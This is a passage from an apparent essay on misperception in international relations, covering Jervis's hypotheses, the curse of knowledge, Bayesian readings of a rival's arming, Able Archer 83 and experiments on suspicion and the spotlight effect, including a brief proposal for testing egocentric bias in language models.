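Listeners can similarly overestimate their own understanding, which leaves them no reason to ask for clarification. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), native Italian speakers listened to Spanish and Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and overestimated their understanding of the speaker's intent more for Spanish. Native Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more for the Chinese variety, so the result cannot be due to one language simply being harder to follow. Listeners were more confident with the language closer to their own, and this confidence statistically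 accounted for their larger overestimates.

Hospital staff face this problem when one doctor takes over patients from another. Chang and colleagues (2010) asked departing interns to name the most important things the incoming intern had understood about each patient, and asked incoming interns what the most important information was. For 60 per cent of patients, the incoming intern did not name what the departing intern considered most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well. Some incoming interns may have understood the information but ranked it differently, so the rate of misunderstanding may be lower than 60 per cent.

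### The displacement task

All these studies of communication involve a message, which makes it hard to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of sending it. Birch and Bloom (2007) used a task without one. They adapted a test of whether young children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In the usual version, a character puts an object somewhere and does not see someone else move it. Three-year-olds often say that she will look where the object really is, whereas adults rarely make this mistake. Birch and Bloom therefore asked adults for probabilities, which can reveal a slight pull towards the wrong answer. The task, which researchers have since given to language models, goes as follows:

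1. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container. Denise also rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one used to be.
3. One group of participants learns only that the violin is in a different container. A second group learns that it is in the red container, and a third that it is in a purple container that stands somewhere else.
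4. Vicki comes back to play her violin. Participants write down the percentage chance that she will look first in each container.

Vicki knows the same things in all three versions, so the groups should give the same answers on average. She is most likely to choose the blue container, but she might go to the red one out of habit because of where it stands. Birch and Bloom reported that participants who knew the violin was in the red container thought Vicki was more likely to choose red, and less likely to choose blue, than participants who did not know where it was. Knowing that it was in the purple container had no comparable effect.

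Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults mainly when they can think of a plausible reason for someone else to act in line with it. The location of the red container provides such a reason, much as the remark about the acquisition did for Diamond Shamrock. In both cases, people who know the answer may overrate a clue that happens to point to it.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the task with larger samples and found a smaller effect. Effects often shrink this way when the first result comes from a modest sample. Suppose that knowing the violin's location shifts answers by 5 percentage points, and a study's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is also 5 points. By the usual test, a shift counts as statistically reliable only if it exceeds about 10 points. Any reliable shift in the right direction found in a study of that size must therefore be at least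 twice the true shift. Larger samples reduce the chance error, so researchers can detect a small effect without exaggerating it.

The smaller effect in the displacement task is important for estimating the size of the curse of knowledge, because that task isolates knowledge better than the communication studies do. It suggests that adults can mostly set aside what they know when they have a clear account of what someone saw and time to think. Participants in the market experiment had the harder task of imagining what readers would infer from a long report, and their bias persisted despite payment and feedback. The size of the error in one kind of task, especially one as extreme as tapping, does not reliably predict its size in another.

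## Assuming that a rival can see one's peaceful intentions

Participants in the displacement task knew exactly what Vicki had seen. Leaders know their own plans in detail but seldom know what a foreign rival has seen. Two of Jervis's hypotheses predict what leaders will assume about how the rival views them.

Jervis's Hypothesis 6 holds that people who work on a plan for a long time overestimate how clear their message will be. He reasoned that they know which pattern in their actions matters and forget that outsiders, who missed the meetings, do not know what to look for. Hypothesis 12 predicts the same confidence in anyone who is not hiding his intentions, even if he has done little planning. The negotiation experiments make both hypotheses plausible for individuals.

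Leaders may also resist learning how they look from outside, because it conflicts with how they see themselves. The historian Raymond Sontag argued that relations between Britain and Germany worsened before the First World War partly because the British did not like to think of themselves as selfish, nor the Germans of themselves as aggressive. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, suggested that to a foreigner the empire must look like a giant that had "gouty fingers and toes" stretching in every direction and screamed whenever anyone came near. Few other Englishmen believed that anyone saw them this way.

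Some officials do not know what the rival is reacting to. Roger Hilsman, who worked in the US State Department under President Kennedy, wrote that people who knew about the secret American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union could understand some Soviet statements better than people who did not.

Leaders can also assume that their firmness is obvious. In 1939 Hitler expected Britain and France to fight, but doubted that they would continue after he defeated Poland. Many Japanese leaders expected the United States to fight only a limited war after Pearl Harbor. According to Jervis, British and American leaders knew their own outlooks so well that they thought others must know them too, so they made little effort to explain that they would keep fighting after early defeats.

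The political scientist Kai Quek found a similar gap in three experiments from 2016, which the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises. Senders could show their resolve to other players by paying a cost they would never recover. Senders with high resolve, which Quek assigned at random, were more likely to pay, but the receivers did not back down, although the senders expected them to. The experiments concerned threats rather than reassurance, but they show that a signal can seem much stronger to its sender than to its receiver.

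### How a rival's fear comes to look like aggression

If a leader overestimates how much a rival knows about him, the mistake may do no harm until the rival arms. If he thinks the rival knows he is harmless, he can see no defensive reason for its new weapons and concludes that it must be planning to attack. The historian Herbert Butterfield described this problem in 1951. He wrote that you may vividly feel your own fear of the other side, but you cannot enter into its fear of you, because you know you mean it no harm and forget that it cannot see inside your mind.

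Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a leader thinks a rival is equally likely to be an aggressor or a defender. An aggressor would arm with probability 0.9. A defender that is afraid of him would arm with probability 0.6. When the rival arms, the probability that it is an aggressor becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

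Now suppose the leader assumes that a defender would know it was safe, and would therefore arm with probability only 0.1. The same event gives a very different answer:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

The leader reasons correctly both times, and he starts without prejudice against the rival. His only mistake is misjudging how a peaceful rival would behave. The table shows how his conclusion depends on that judgement.

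| Leader's estimate of the chance that a defender would arm | Belief in aggression if the rival arms | Belief in aggression if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1: the defender knows it is safe | 90% | 10% |
| 0.35: the defender may or may not know | 72% | 13% |
| 0.6: the defender is afraid | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9: the defender arms as readily as an aggressor | 50% | 50% |

A leader who thinks his harmlessness is obvious also finds a rival's restraint more reassuring than he should. But a frightened defender will arm more often than not, so a leader facing one will usually make the more dangerous mistake of reading too much aggression into arming. The error grows with repetition. If the rival decides separately whether to arm in each of two years, and arms both times, the leader's belief that the rival is an aggressor should rise to 69 per cent. If he assumes that a defender would feel safe, it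 rises to 99 per cent.

If he then arms, he gives a peaceful rival more to fear. Suppose this raises the chance that a peaceful rival will arm from 0.6 to 0.8. If he starts again from even odds, another round of arming by the rival should raise his belief that it is aggressive to only 53 per cent, because nearly any frightened state would do the same. The rival's behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of its aims, even as he becomes surer of them.

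Richard Perle, then an aide to the American senator Henry Jackson, argued that if the United States was unsure of Soviet intentions, it should build up its forces. It would need them if the Soviet Union was aggressive, he said, and would only have wasted money if not. This reasoning holds only if peaceful Soviet leaders would not feel threatened and build more weapons themselves. Jervis cited it as an example of leaders expecting others to understand their motives.

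Leaders occasionally make the opposite mistake and wrongly attribute a rival's hostility to fear. Jervis mentions that the British in the 1930s believed German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, and that the Israelis believed before the 1973 war that Egypt feared an attack. Someone who expects a frightened defender to arm as readily as an aggressor learns nothing about a rival's intentions from seeing it arm, as in the last row of the table. Assuming that every hostile act comes from fear would therefore be as unsafe as assuming that none does.

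### Bombing limits in the Second World War

For the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit what their aircraft bombed. The political scientist George Quester studied why these limits failed, and Jervis used his account to illustrate Hypothesis 6. Each side knew which limits it was trying to keep and why it had made any apparent exceptions, and wrongly assumed both were just as clear to the enemy.

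The German attack on Rotterdam in May 1940 was one such exception. German troops were fighting for the city, so German leaders could regard the raid as support for a ground battle and consistent with a policy of restraint. An observer in London who did not know about the policy could more easily take the raid as evidence that Germany had no such policy.

A second cause was that neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither realised how much damage it was doing outside its intended targets. Jervis treated this under Hypothesis 7, which concerns actions that convey the wrong message because they do not turn out as planned. A crew might aim at a railway yard and hit the houses beside it. The people living there would know where the bombs had fallen, but not that the crew had been ordered to hit the yard.

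Quester's account therefore supports Hypothesis 6 but doesn't show how much difference the misperception made. Inaccurate bombing could have ended the limits even if each government had fully understood the other's intentions. The two countries were also already at war, so each had good reason to distrust any explanation from the other.

### The American advance in Korea

The Korean War shows both steps of the argument more clearly. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and a mainly American force fighting under the United Nations flag drove its army back. By autumn this force was advancing towards the Yalu River, on the border with China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them.

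When China intervened in force, American leaders, in Jervis's account, still believed the advance had given it no reason for alarm, so they decided that only unremitting hostility to the United States could explain the attack. They could instead have treated the intervention as evidence that they had misjudged how the advance looked from Beijing.

Indian leaders clearly understood China's point of view during the Korean War in 1950. But when China attacked India in 1962, they thought the attack was unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible. Soviet leaders also apparently did not see why their invasion of Afghanistan had alarmed the West, and thought the Western response was part of a hostile plan that would have gone ahead anyway. The Indian example suggests that people can recognise a rival's fear when someone else has caused it, yet miss it when they have caused it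 themselves. But there is only one example of each kind, and differences between the two wars could also explain the contrast.

Statements meant to help can also look like threats. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable, and his foreign minister later warned that war could break out there. Jervis thought the Soviets might have believed they were keeping a promise to consult the United States about threats to peace. The Americans took the remarks as threats, and when war came that autumn, they complained that Moscow had failed to warn them.

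### Innocence for effect, and reasonable doubt

A leader who says his good intentions are obvious may not believe they are. Whatever Acheson privately thought, he had reason to say that China was in no danger, since the claim might calm Beijing and answer critics at home. Jervis noted that historians have to separate a leader's true beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds. Private records are better evidence of true beliefs than speeches are. Behaviour is too, because leaders who expected to alarm a rival would probably prepare for its response.

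The rival may also have good reason to doubt the claim. An aggressor would claim peaceful intentions as readily as a defender, so by Bayes' rule the claim alone should hardly change the rival's beliefs. Intentions also change. Within a few months, American aims in Korea had grown from defending the South to uniting the country. Even if Chinese leaders accepted that Washington did not want to invade China, they could not know what a later American government might do with an army on the Yalu. They would also have lost a friendly state on their border.

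This objection shows that the rival's suspicion need not be a misperception. But a leader who thinks he has already removed that suspicion is still wrong about what the rival believes, whether or not the belief is reasonable. The better the rival's reasons for doubt, the less excuse the leader has for overlooking it.

The two sides may also have a real conflict that making their intentions clearer would not resolve, as the United States and Japan did in the 1930s. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War, and that Britain and France enlarged a trivial dispute by reacting to each other's moves. Another historian, Geoffrey Blainey, replied that they were competing for control of North America from the start, and began with small moves because each underestimated the other's willingness to fight. If Blainey is right, each side correctly saw the other as a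 threat to something it valued.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff rehearsed decisions and messages without moving troops. From 7 to 11 November 1983, they practised going from conventional to nuclear war against the Soviet Union. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

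In the familiar account, Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a real nuclear attack and came close to striking first. NATO staff knew they were only rehearsing, so the episode would be an example of people overlooking how their actions appeared to a rival. The account relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow about an alert at American bases.

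In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, concluded that Soviet military leaders might have been seriously worried, but admitted that it was hard to gauge how much. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, went further in a 2016 book, arguing that the Soviet side feared the exercise could be a real attack and was preparing for one.

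*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) rejects this account, using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries. In a report written before the exercise, the East German military described the script accurately and said that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet forces also monitored the channels NATO would use to order a nuclear strike, and believed they would recognise a real order.

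Jones and the advisory board had given a large role in their accounts to Project RYaN, a Soviet-led intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that its designers did not finalize its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Some Soviet air and missile units raised their readiness during the exercise, but they returned to normal on 9 November. Miles gives that as the day the scenario moved to nuclear use, which would have been the worst time to relax if they feared an attack disguised as an exercise. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November, though it had held an emergency meeting about the airliner in September.

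Miles has the stronger evidence about what the Soviet leadership believed. Nearly all the documents in Jones's collection are Western, so they mainly show what Western officials thought Soviet leaders feared. The Eastern records are incomplete, though, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was also seriously ill and working from bed, so the Politburo's records may not cover everything he discussed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. He also quotes former Soviet officials who denied there had been a war scare, but they may have had reasons to deny it, just as Gordievsky may have had reasons to exaggerate.

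Soviet leaders could have feared American policy without expecting an attack in November 1983. Miles himself describes their alarm at accurate new American missiles and President Reagan's planned missile defence, which together might have let the United States strike first and survive. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Such fear is enough to make a defender arm, so the Bayes example could still apply to the 1980s arms race even if there was no war scare that November.

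American officials had some awareness of this fear. While planning the exercise, the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it, to signal that it was only a rehearsal. A week after it ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended to do it. He then wondered what the Soviets had that anyone would want. He realised that his intentions were not obvious, but still found it hard to see why anyone would doubt them. A private diary is better evidence of what he believed than a speech would be.

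If Miles is right, Warsaw Pact observers understood the exercise correctly, but they had help from a spy in Brussels, intercepted signals and years of experience with similar exercises. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis had suggested that Soviet spying might sometimes benefit both sides, if it gave Moscow convincing evidence that American motives were defensive.

### Asking people to take the rival's view

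An obvious remedy is to ask people to imagine the situation as the rival sees it. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that President Joe Biden reportedly considered "strategic empathy" essential to his foreign policy, but describes the evidence linking empathy to international cooperation as surprisingly limited.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) studied the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. They tested perspective-taking as a remedy in parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries showed the thinking that the dilemma predicts, especially those in China. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. According to the abstract published by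 the University of Hong Kong, perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identities and goals.

Bayes' rule suggests how this could happen, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Someone who takes the rival's view may realise that a defender could be afraid, and so raise her estimate of its chance of arming from 0.1 to 0.6. She would then treat arming as weaker evidence of aggression. But she may instead imagine a rival that resents her country and wants what it has, and so become more confident that it is an aggressor. If she starts out 80 per cent sure of this rather than 50, her confidence rises to 86 per cent when the rival arms, even if she uses the correct figure of 0.6 for a frightened defender. In a monograph on American and Chinese patterns of judgement, Abbe (2026) also warned that perspective-taking carries risks.

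Telling people about the problem may not help much either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) reported parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider factors that scholars expect to reduce such fears, including trade, nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and pointed out that the dilemma works in both directions. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat.

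These experiments studied ordinary citizens, who do not command armies or read intelligence reports, but leaders may differ from them less than expected. In a 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, Kertzer found that political scientists had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions.

Advisers may not correct a leader's mistake. In three large group experiments, Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and two colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, such as undervaluing an offer because a rival made it. The experiments did not test the belief that one's own peaceful intentions are obvious. Discussion might do less to correct that belief, because a leader's advisers usually know the same plans and have attended the same meetings.

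## Believing that others' actions are aimed at oneself

A leader who thinks his peaceful intentions are obvious needs some other explanation for a rival's hostility. Jervis's Hypothesis 11 predicts that he will attribute it to the rival's own motives. When the rival does something the leader likes, the leader will tend to think his own actions caused it. Jervis added that people who suffer harm tend to believe the other side intended it.

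His example of taking too much credit comes from the diplomat and historian George Kennan. After the Russian Revolution, official and unofficial American representatives protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions. When the Bolsheviks changed their position, the representatives thought this was largely because of their influence. They may have been partly right, but judging how much the protests mattered would require evidence of what the Bolsheviks would have done without them.

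Jervis's example of misreading unwelcome behaviour was Neville Chamberlain, who did not see that Hitler was acting partly on a belief that the British were weak. Jervis thought leaders more often fail to see that the other side is afraid of them, as American leaders did in Korea.

According to Hypothesis 11, people overrate their importance in some cases and underrate it in others. These claims are consistent because causing an act is different from being its target. A leader who says "they attacked us because they hate us" denies having provoked the attack and assumes that it was about his country, and he could be wrong on either point.

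### Four readings of a harmful act

Suppose a newcomer to a company finds out that nobody invited her to a meeting. She could explain this in at least four ways.

| Reading | What the organiser did | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | He forgot her | He forgets long-serving staff too, and apologises when someone tells him |
| Side effect | He wanted a small meeting and accepted that some people would miss it | He invites her when there is more room |
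| Aimed at a class | He wanted to keep newcomers out | Other newcomers get no invitation either, and hers start to arrive once she is no longer new |
| Aimed at her | He wanted to keep her out | He invites other newcomers with the same job, and goes to some trouble to avoid her |

She misses the meeting in all four cases, so she can infer little about the organiser's intention from the harm. She can learn more from what happened to other people. Say she starts by giving a 40 per cent probability that he was forgetful, 30 that he wanted a small meeting, 20 that he was keeping newcomers out, and 10 that he was avoiding only her. She then learns that none of the other three newcomers received an invitation. The chance of that might be 10, 30, 80 and 5 per cent under the four readings, in the same order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he was avoiding her in particular falls from 10 per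 cent to about 2, which makes the act look less personal. But the probability that he left her out on purpose, either as a newcomer or as herself, rises from 30 per cent to 56, which makes it look more hostile.

Even a deliberate attack may have little to do with its victim. Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 mainly to get at France.

*The Sinister Attribution Error* (Kramer, 1994) begins with an exchange from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. The airman Yossarian insists that the enemy is trying to kill him, and another airman replies that the enemy is shooting at everyone. Yossarian asks what difference that makes. He is in the same danger either way while he flies, but if the gunners shoot at every American aircraft, he will be safe from them once he stops flying, whereas he may not be if they are after him personally.

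### The spotlight effect

To think that others' actions are aimed at you, you usually have to think that they have noticed you, and people also overestimate how much others notice them. In the best-known experiment on the spotlight effect, Gilovich and colleagues had 15 Cornell students put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students there would have been embarrassed to wear. Each wearer entered a room where a few other students were filling in questionnaires, and then estimated how many of them could say who was on the shirt. On average, wearers predicted that 46 per cent of the observers could, but only 23 per cent could. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few wearers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 9 to 38 percentage points.

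Thirty other students watched a video of the procedure and estimated the same quantity. Their estimates were much lower than the wearers', whether or not the experimenters told them that the picture showed Manilow. Knowing who was on the shirt and believing that people generally notice T-shirts therefore do not fully explain the wearers' error.

Another 15 students chose a shirt they would be happy to wear, with a picture of Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King. They predicted that 48 per cent of observers would be able to name the person, but only 8 per cent could. The predictions were almost the same as in the first experiment, and Gilovich and colleagues suspected that fewer observers noticed the second set of shirts because they had a more absorbing questionnaire to fill in. The larger gap therefore does not show that people overestimate attention more when they are proud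 of how they look.

The wearers still had some idea of how visible they were. In the Manilow experiment, those who made higher estimates tended to have been noticed by more observers (the correlation was 0.50).

Two further experiments tested the anchoring account. In the first, 44 students wore a shirt showing the rapper Vanilla Ice, and the experimenters asked whether they had considered other numbers before giving their estimate. Of the 30 who had considered only higher or only lower numbers, 23 had considered higher ones, as they would if they had started high and adjusted downwards. In the second, some students entered the room as soon as they had put on the Manilow shirt, while others first spent 15 minutes alone getting used to it. The first group predicted that 51 per cent of observers would know who was on the shirt, and the second predicted 37 per cent. This is good evidence for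 anchoring, because the delay did not change what observers could see, so it must have lowered the wearers' starting point by making the shirt seem less conspicuous to them.

### From being noticed to being the target

People overestimate how far others' actions are directed at themselves. The psychologist Allan Fenigstein studied this self-as-target bias in experiments published in 1984. An unprepared student, for example, feels sure that the teacher will call on her. Gilovich and colleagues describe children whose baseball coaches put them in right field, where the ball seldom goes, because they play badly. The children still expect the next ball to come to them, and believe the other team has spotted their weakness and is aiming at it.

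People can make this error without perceiving hostility. A theatregoer, for example, may feel that the lead actress is speaking mainly to him. In a 2014 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Roderick Kramer, a social psychologist there, distinguishes two mistakes. The first is to assume that events are about oneself, as when someone who wasn't invited to a meeting concludes that her colleagues discussed her and decided to leave her out. The second, the sinister attribution error, is to give harmless behaviour a malicious explanation. She could make the second mistake without the first, for example by deciding that the organiser dislikes everyone.

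It is hard to prove that one person has overestimated her chance of being the target, but easier to prove that a group has. If a teacher is about to call on exactly one of 30 students, the students' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100 per cent, an average of 3.3 per cent each. If their estimates average 10 per cent, they add up to 300 per cent, so the group must be overestimating, even if a few students have good reason to expect a question. The same check would work for governments if an aggressor could attack only one of several neighbours.

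### Suspicion among business students

Kramer adapted Fenigstein's method to an American business school. He gave 204 MBA students, half in their first year and half in their second, eight short descriptions of another student doing something that might be a breach of trust. For each description, the students rated the likelihood of a personal explanation and of an impersonal one on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, someone who passes you in a corridor without saying hello may be angry with you or thinking about a traffic ticket.

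First-year students rated the personal explanations 3.92 on average when the other person was in the second year and 3.33 when he was in the first. Second-year students rated them about 3.4 in both cases. Newcomers were therefore more suspicious mainly of people who had been there longer. On average, students still found the impersonal explanations more likely (4.68 against 3.53), as Fenigstein had also found. Most people in these studies did not immediately conclude that an ambiguous act was about them, but some considered it more likely than others did.

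It is also unclear whether the first-year students were wrong. The incidents were imaginary, so there was no true explanation to compare their answers with. Second-year students might have looked down on newcomers, in which case the slight would have been deliberate but aimed at newcomers as a group. The first-year students had only two explanations to rate, so they had no good way to report this.

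### The dot that did not move

Kramer's second experiment did have a right answer. Each of 56 MBA students sat in a dark room, believing that they and five others controlled a point of light on a screen with joysticks. While the light stayed in the centre, everyone earned one cent a second. If someone moved it into his own part of the screen, he would earn 1.5 cents a second and the others 0.5 each, reducing the group's total from 6 cents to 4.

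In fact the joysticks did nothing and the dot never moved. A stationary light in the dark seems to drift because the viewer's eyes make small movements. Kramer told the participants that the dot might also drift by itself, so they always had an innocent explanation for what they saw.

Half the participants thought a video camera was recording how well they coped. During a break, half wrote about the other players' motives and strategies, and the rest wrote about their experience with computers.

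| Condition | Suspicion of others (1–7) | Instances of cheating reported | Trustworthiness of group (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording, wrote about computers | 3.71 | 35 | 4.57 |
| No recording, wrote about motives | 4.85 | 64 | 2.78 |
| Recording, wrote about computers | 5.07 | 53 | 3.00 |
| Recording, wrote about motives | 5.35 | 58 | 2.71 |

Nobody had cheated, so every figure for cheating is too high. But the experimenter had given the participants false information, and even those in the first row reported 35 instances, so the difference between that row and the others is better evidence of bias. Feeling watched and thinking about others' motives each seem to have made people more suspicious, though combining the two made little further difference. Writing about motives also made people more confident in their judgements, raising their average confidence from 4.46 to 5.10.

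Some of this effect may have come from the writing task, because asking participants to imagine the other players' strategies implies that those players have strategies. Kramer's argument is also about people taking things personally, but a cheat in this game would have taken money from all five other players. The experiment shows that people can become too suspicious of a group, but not that they think the group is targeting them in particular.

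### Suspicion outside the laboratory

Hostile attribution means reading hostile intent into an ambiguous harm. Lopes, Kamau and Jaspal (2018) studied it in *Coping With Perceived Abusive Supervision*, using a survey of 90 British workers and an experiment with 100. Workers with abusive supervisors were more prone to paranoia, which made them more likely to see malice in innocent events, such as tripping over something or hearing colleagues laugh.

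Their suspicion may be partly reasonable. Kramer distinguishes distrust based on a history with particular people from distrust that someone has of everyone in advance. A worker whose manager mistreats her has good reason to distrust the manager, but much less reason to distrust the colleagues laughing in the corridor, unless they have joined in the mistreatment before.

People can be suspicious of pleasant behaviour too. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007) reports four experiments in which shoppers reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted. Under Hypothesis 11, we would expect a shopper to take credit for a compliment. Perhaps she doesn't because she knows that salespeople have a reason to flatter everyone. Distrusting their compliments is a sensible rule, but she may apply it in situations where it doesn't fit.

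### Familiarity or self-esteem

Jervis gave two explanations for why people take too much credit for behaviour they like. Feeling influential is gratifying, and people know more about their own part in someone else's decision than about anything else that went into it. Both explanations fit the Americans who protested to the Bolsheviks, but they make different predictions in other cases.

| Case | Familiarity account | Self-esteem account |
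|---|---|---|
| A rival does what you worked for | You overrate your influence | You overrate your influence |
| A rival reacts badly to something you knew would provoke it | You overrate your influence | You underrate your influence |
| A rival reacts badly to something you thought was harmless | You underrate your influence | You underrate your influence |
| You do something embarrassing in public | You overrate how many people noticed | You underrate how many people noticed |

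Only the second and fourth cases can distinguish the two accounts, but most of Jervis's examples of unwelcome behaviour belong to the third. American leaders in 1950, for example, did not think their advance threatened China, so they could have overlooked their own influence even if they had no wish to protect their self-esteem.

In the fourth case, the spotlight experiments favour familiarity as the explanation. Students overestimated how many people noticed their shirt, whether it was embarrassing or flattering. Gilovich and colleagues also had 193 students discuss the problems of inner cities in small groups and then guess how the others would rank them. Students overestimated their rank by 0.15 of a place for advancing the discussion, 0.66 for making speech errors and 0.55 for making offensive comments. If they had mainly wanted to think well of themselves, they should have expected others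 to overlook their mistakes.

But these students judged how much others noticed, not why others acted as they did. Someone can believe the whole room saw her mistake and still deny that it caused the argument that followed. To test Hypothesis 11 directly, an experimenter could have people knowingly provoke a partner in a game, then ask them how much of the partner's retaliation was a response to what they had done.

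Familiarity alone does less to explain the suspicions of Kramer's first-year students. At the start of their first term they hardly knew anyone, yet they were more suspicious of second-year students than of one another. Kramer attributes this to newcomers worrying about their standing and looking to senior people for signs of it. But the first-year students also knew from experience what it was like to be new, busy and nervous, which may have made their classmates' behaviour easier to excuse.

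### Language models as targets

Nobody seems to have measured whether language models overestimate how often others' actions are aimed at them. To test this, a researcher would have to describe an incident to a model twice with the same facts, once as happening to the model and once as happening to another agent, and compare the probabilities it assigns to a deliberate attack. Asking the model why one character harmed another would not settle the question, because the model would be judging as a bystander.

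Missing information alone might also lead an AI agent to conclude that someone is singling it out. If a server refuses requests from every agent, each agent's context window may contain only the refusals it received. A researcher could test this by adding the other agents' refusals to the context window. If the agent then stopped concluding that it was being singled out, missing information would be a better explanation than egocentric bias.

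## Seeing rivals as more united and coordinated than they are

According to Jervis's Hypothesis 9, people tend to see others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Someone left out of a meeting by a colleague only has to work out what that one person meant. But a government acts through thousands of people, and an observer who asks what "Germany" meant by an act has already assumed that a single intention lay behind it.

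### How separate acts come to look like one policy

An observer abroad sees what a government does, but not the bargaining behind a compromise or the officer who misunderstood his orders. According to Jervis's Hypothesis 7, the act may differ from what the government intended. According to Hypothesis 10, the observer gets most of his information about the government from its foreign ministry. When he looks for a purpose that explains everything he has seen, he can usually find one by assuming a single plan. Jervis cites the analyst A. W. Marshall, who criticised Western explanations of Soviet military forces for overlooking internal bargaining.

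In Samoa, American and German consuls both exceeded their orders. In 1886 the American consul, Berthold Greenebaum, proclaimed a protectorate over the islands without authorisation, and Washington soon disavowed it. In early 1889 the German consul, Wilhelm Knappe, declared martial law after Samoan fighters killed German sailors, and Bismarck disavowed him.

Even so, each government tended to assume that both its own agents and the other side's were following orders. This complicates Jervis's explanation that people overrate a rival's unity because they know about quarrels only on their own side. Officials in Washington knew about disputes in their own cabinet but had little idea what their consul was doing across the Pacific. Distance can therefore make leaders overrate their own side's discipline as well.

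Diplomats who hear mainly from one department can misjudge a government's intentions, as happened with Japan in 1918. Britain and France wanted Japan to send troops to Siberia after the Bolshevik Revolution, and they wrongly believed it was willing to do so with their agreement but without American consent. According to Jervis, this was partly because Allied ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to the minority of Japanese leaders who favoured acting without it. Japan sent troops that August, after the United States had proposed a joint expedition.

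America's allies may have made a similar mistake in the 1960s about the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles. They dealt mainly with the American officials who supported it most. A foreign ministry can also make a government look less dangerous than it is. German diplomats often misled foreign governments about Nazi policy because they did not know Hitler's plans or did not sympathise with them.

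It is usually hard to show that an observer has overrated a rival's unity, because nobody can measure unity exactly. In a case Jervis mentions, the political scientist Charles Clapp reported that Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united. They cannot both be right, so even without an exact measure, we can tell that at least one party overrated its rival's unity relative to its own.

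### Two U-2 flights on 27 October 1962

An incident during the Cuban missile crisis shows how easily an unplanned act can look like policy. A Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President Kennedy and his advisers discussed this as a Soviet escalation, but Soviet generals in Cuba had ordered it without Moscow's approval. The next day, Khrushchev wrote to Fidel Castro as though the Cubans had shot down the plane.

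Meanwhile, another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had left Alaska to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was using to navigate, and he strayed over the far east of Siberia. Before he made it back to Alaska, Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect him.

Soviet leaders could have seen the flight as the last reconnaissance before a nuclear attack, since American bombers were already on high alert. In his 28 October letter to Kennedy, Khrushchev asked whether the flight was a provocation and pointed out that his forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a serious navigational error.

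Neither leader acted on the worst interpretation. Kennedy did not retaliate for Anderson's death, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in the same letter in which he complained about Maultsby's flight. Khrushchev's restraint is surprising because, according to Jervis, Soviet leaders seemed to believe as a matter of doctrine that nothing is accidental. But both men badly wanted to avoid war, which gave them a reason to accept an innocent explanation. The case shows how an observer could mistake unconnected acts for a plan, but not how often leaders make that mistake.

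### Why chance events can look planned

Suppose a rival has 200 ships, aircraft and outposts near a border. Each has a 1 per cent chance each week of doing something provocative by mistake or on its own initiative. One week, three of them do. An observer might multiply 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, get one in a million, and conclude that the rival must have planned all three incidents.

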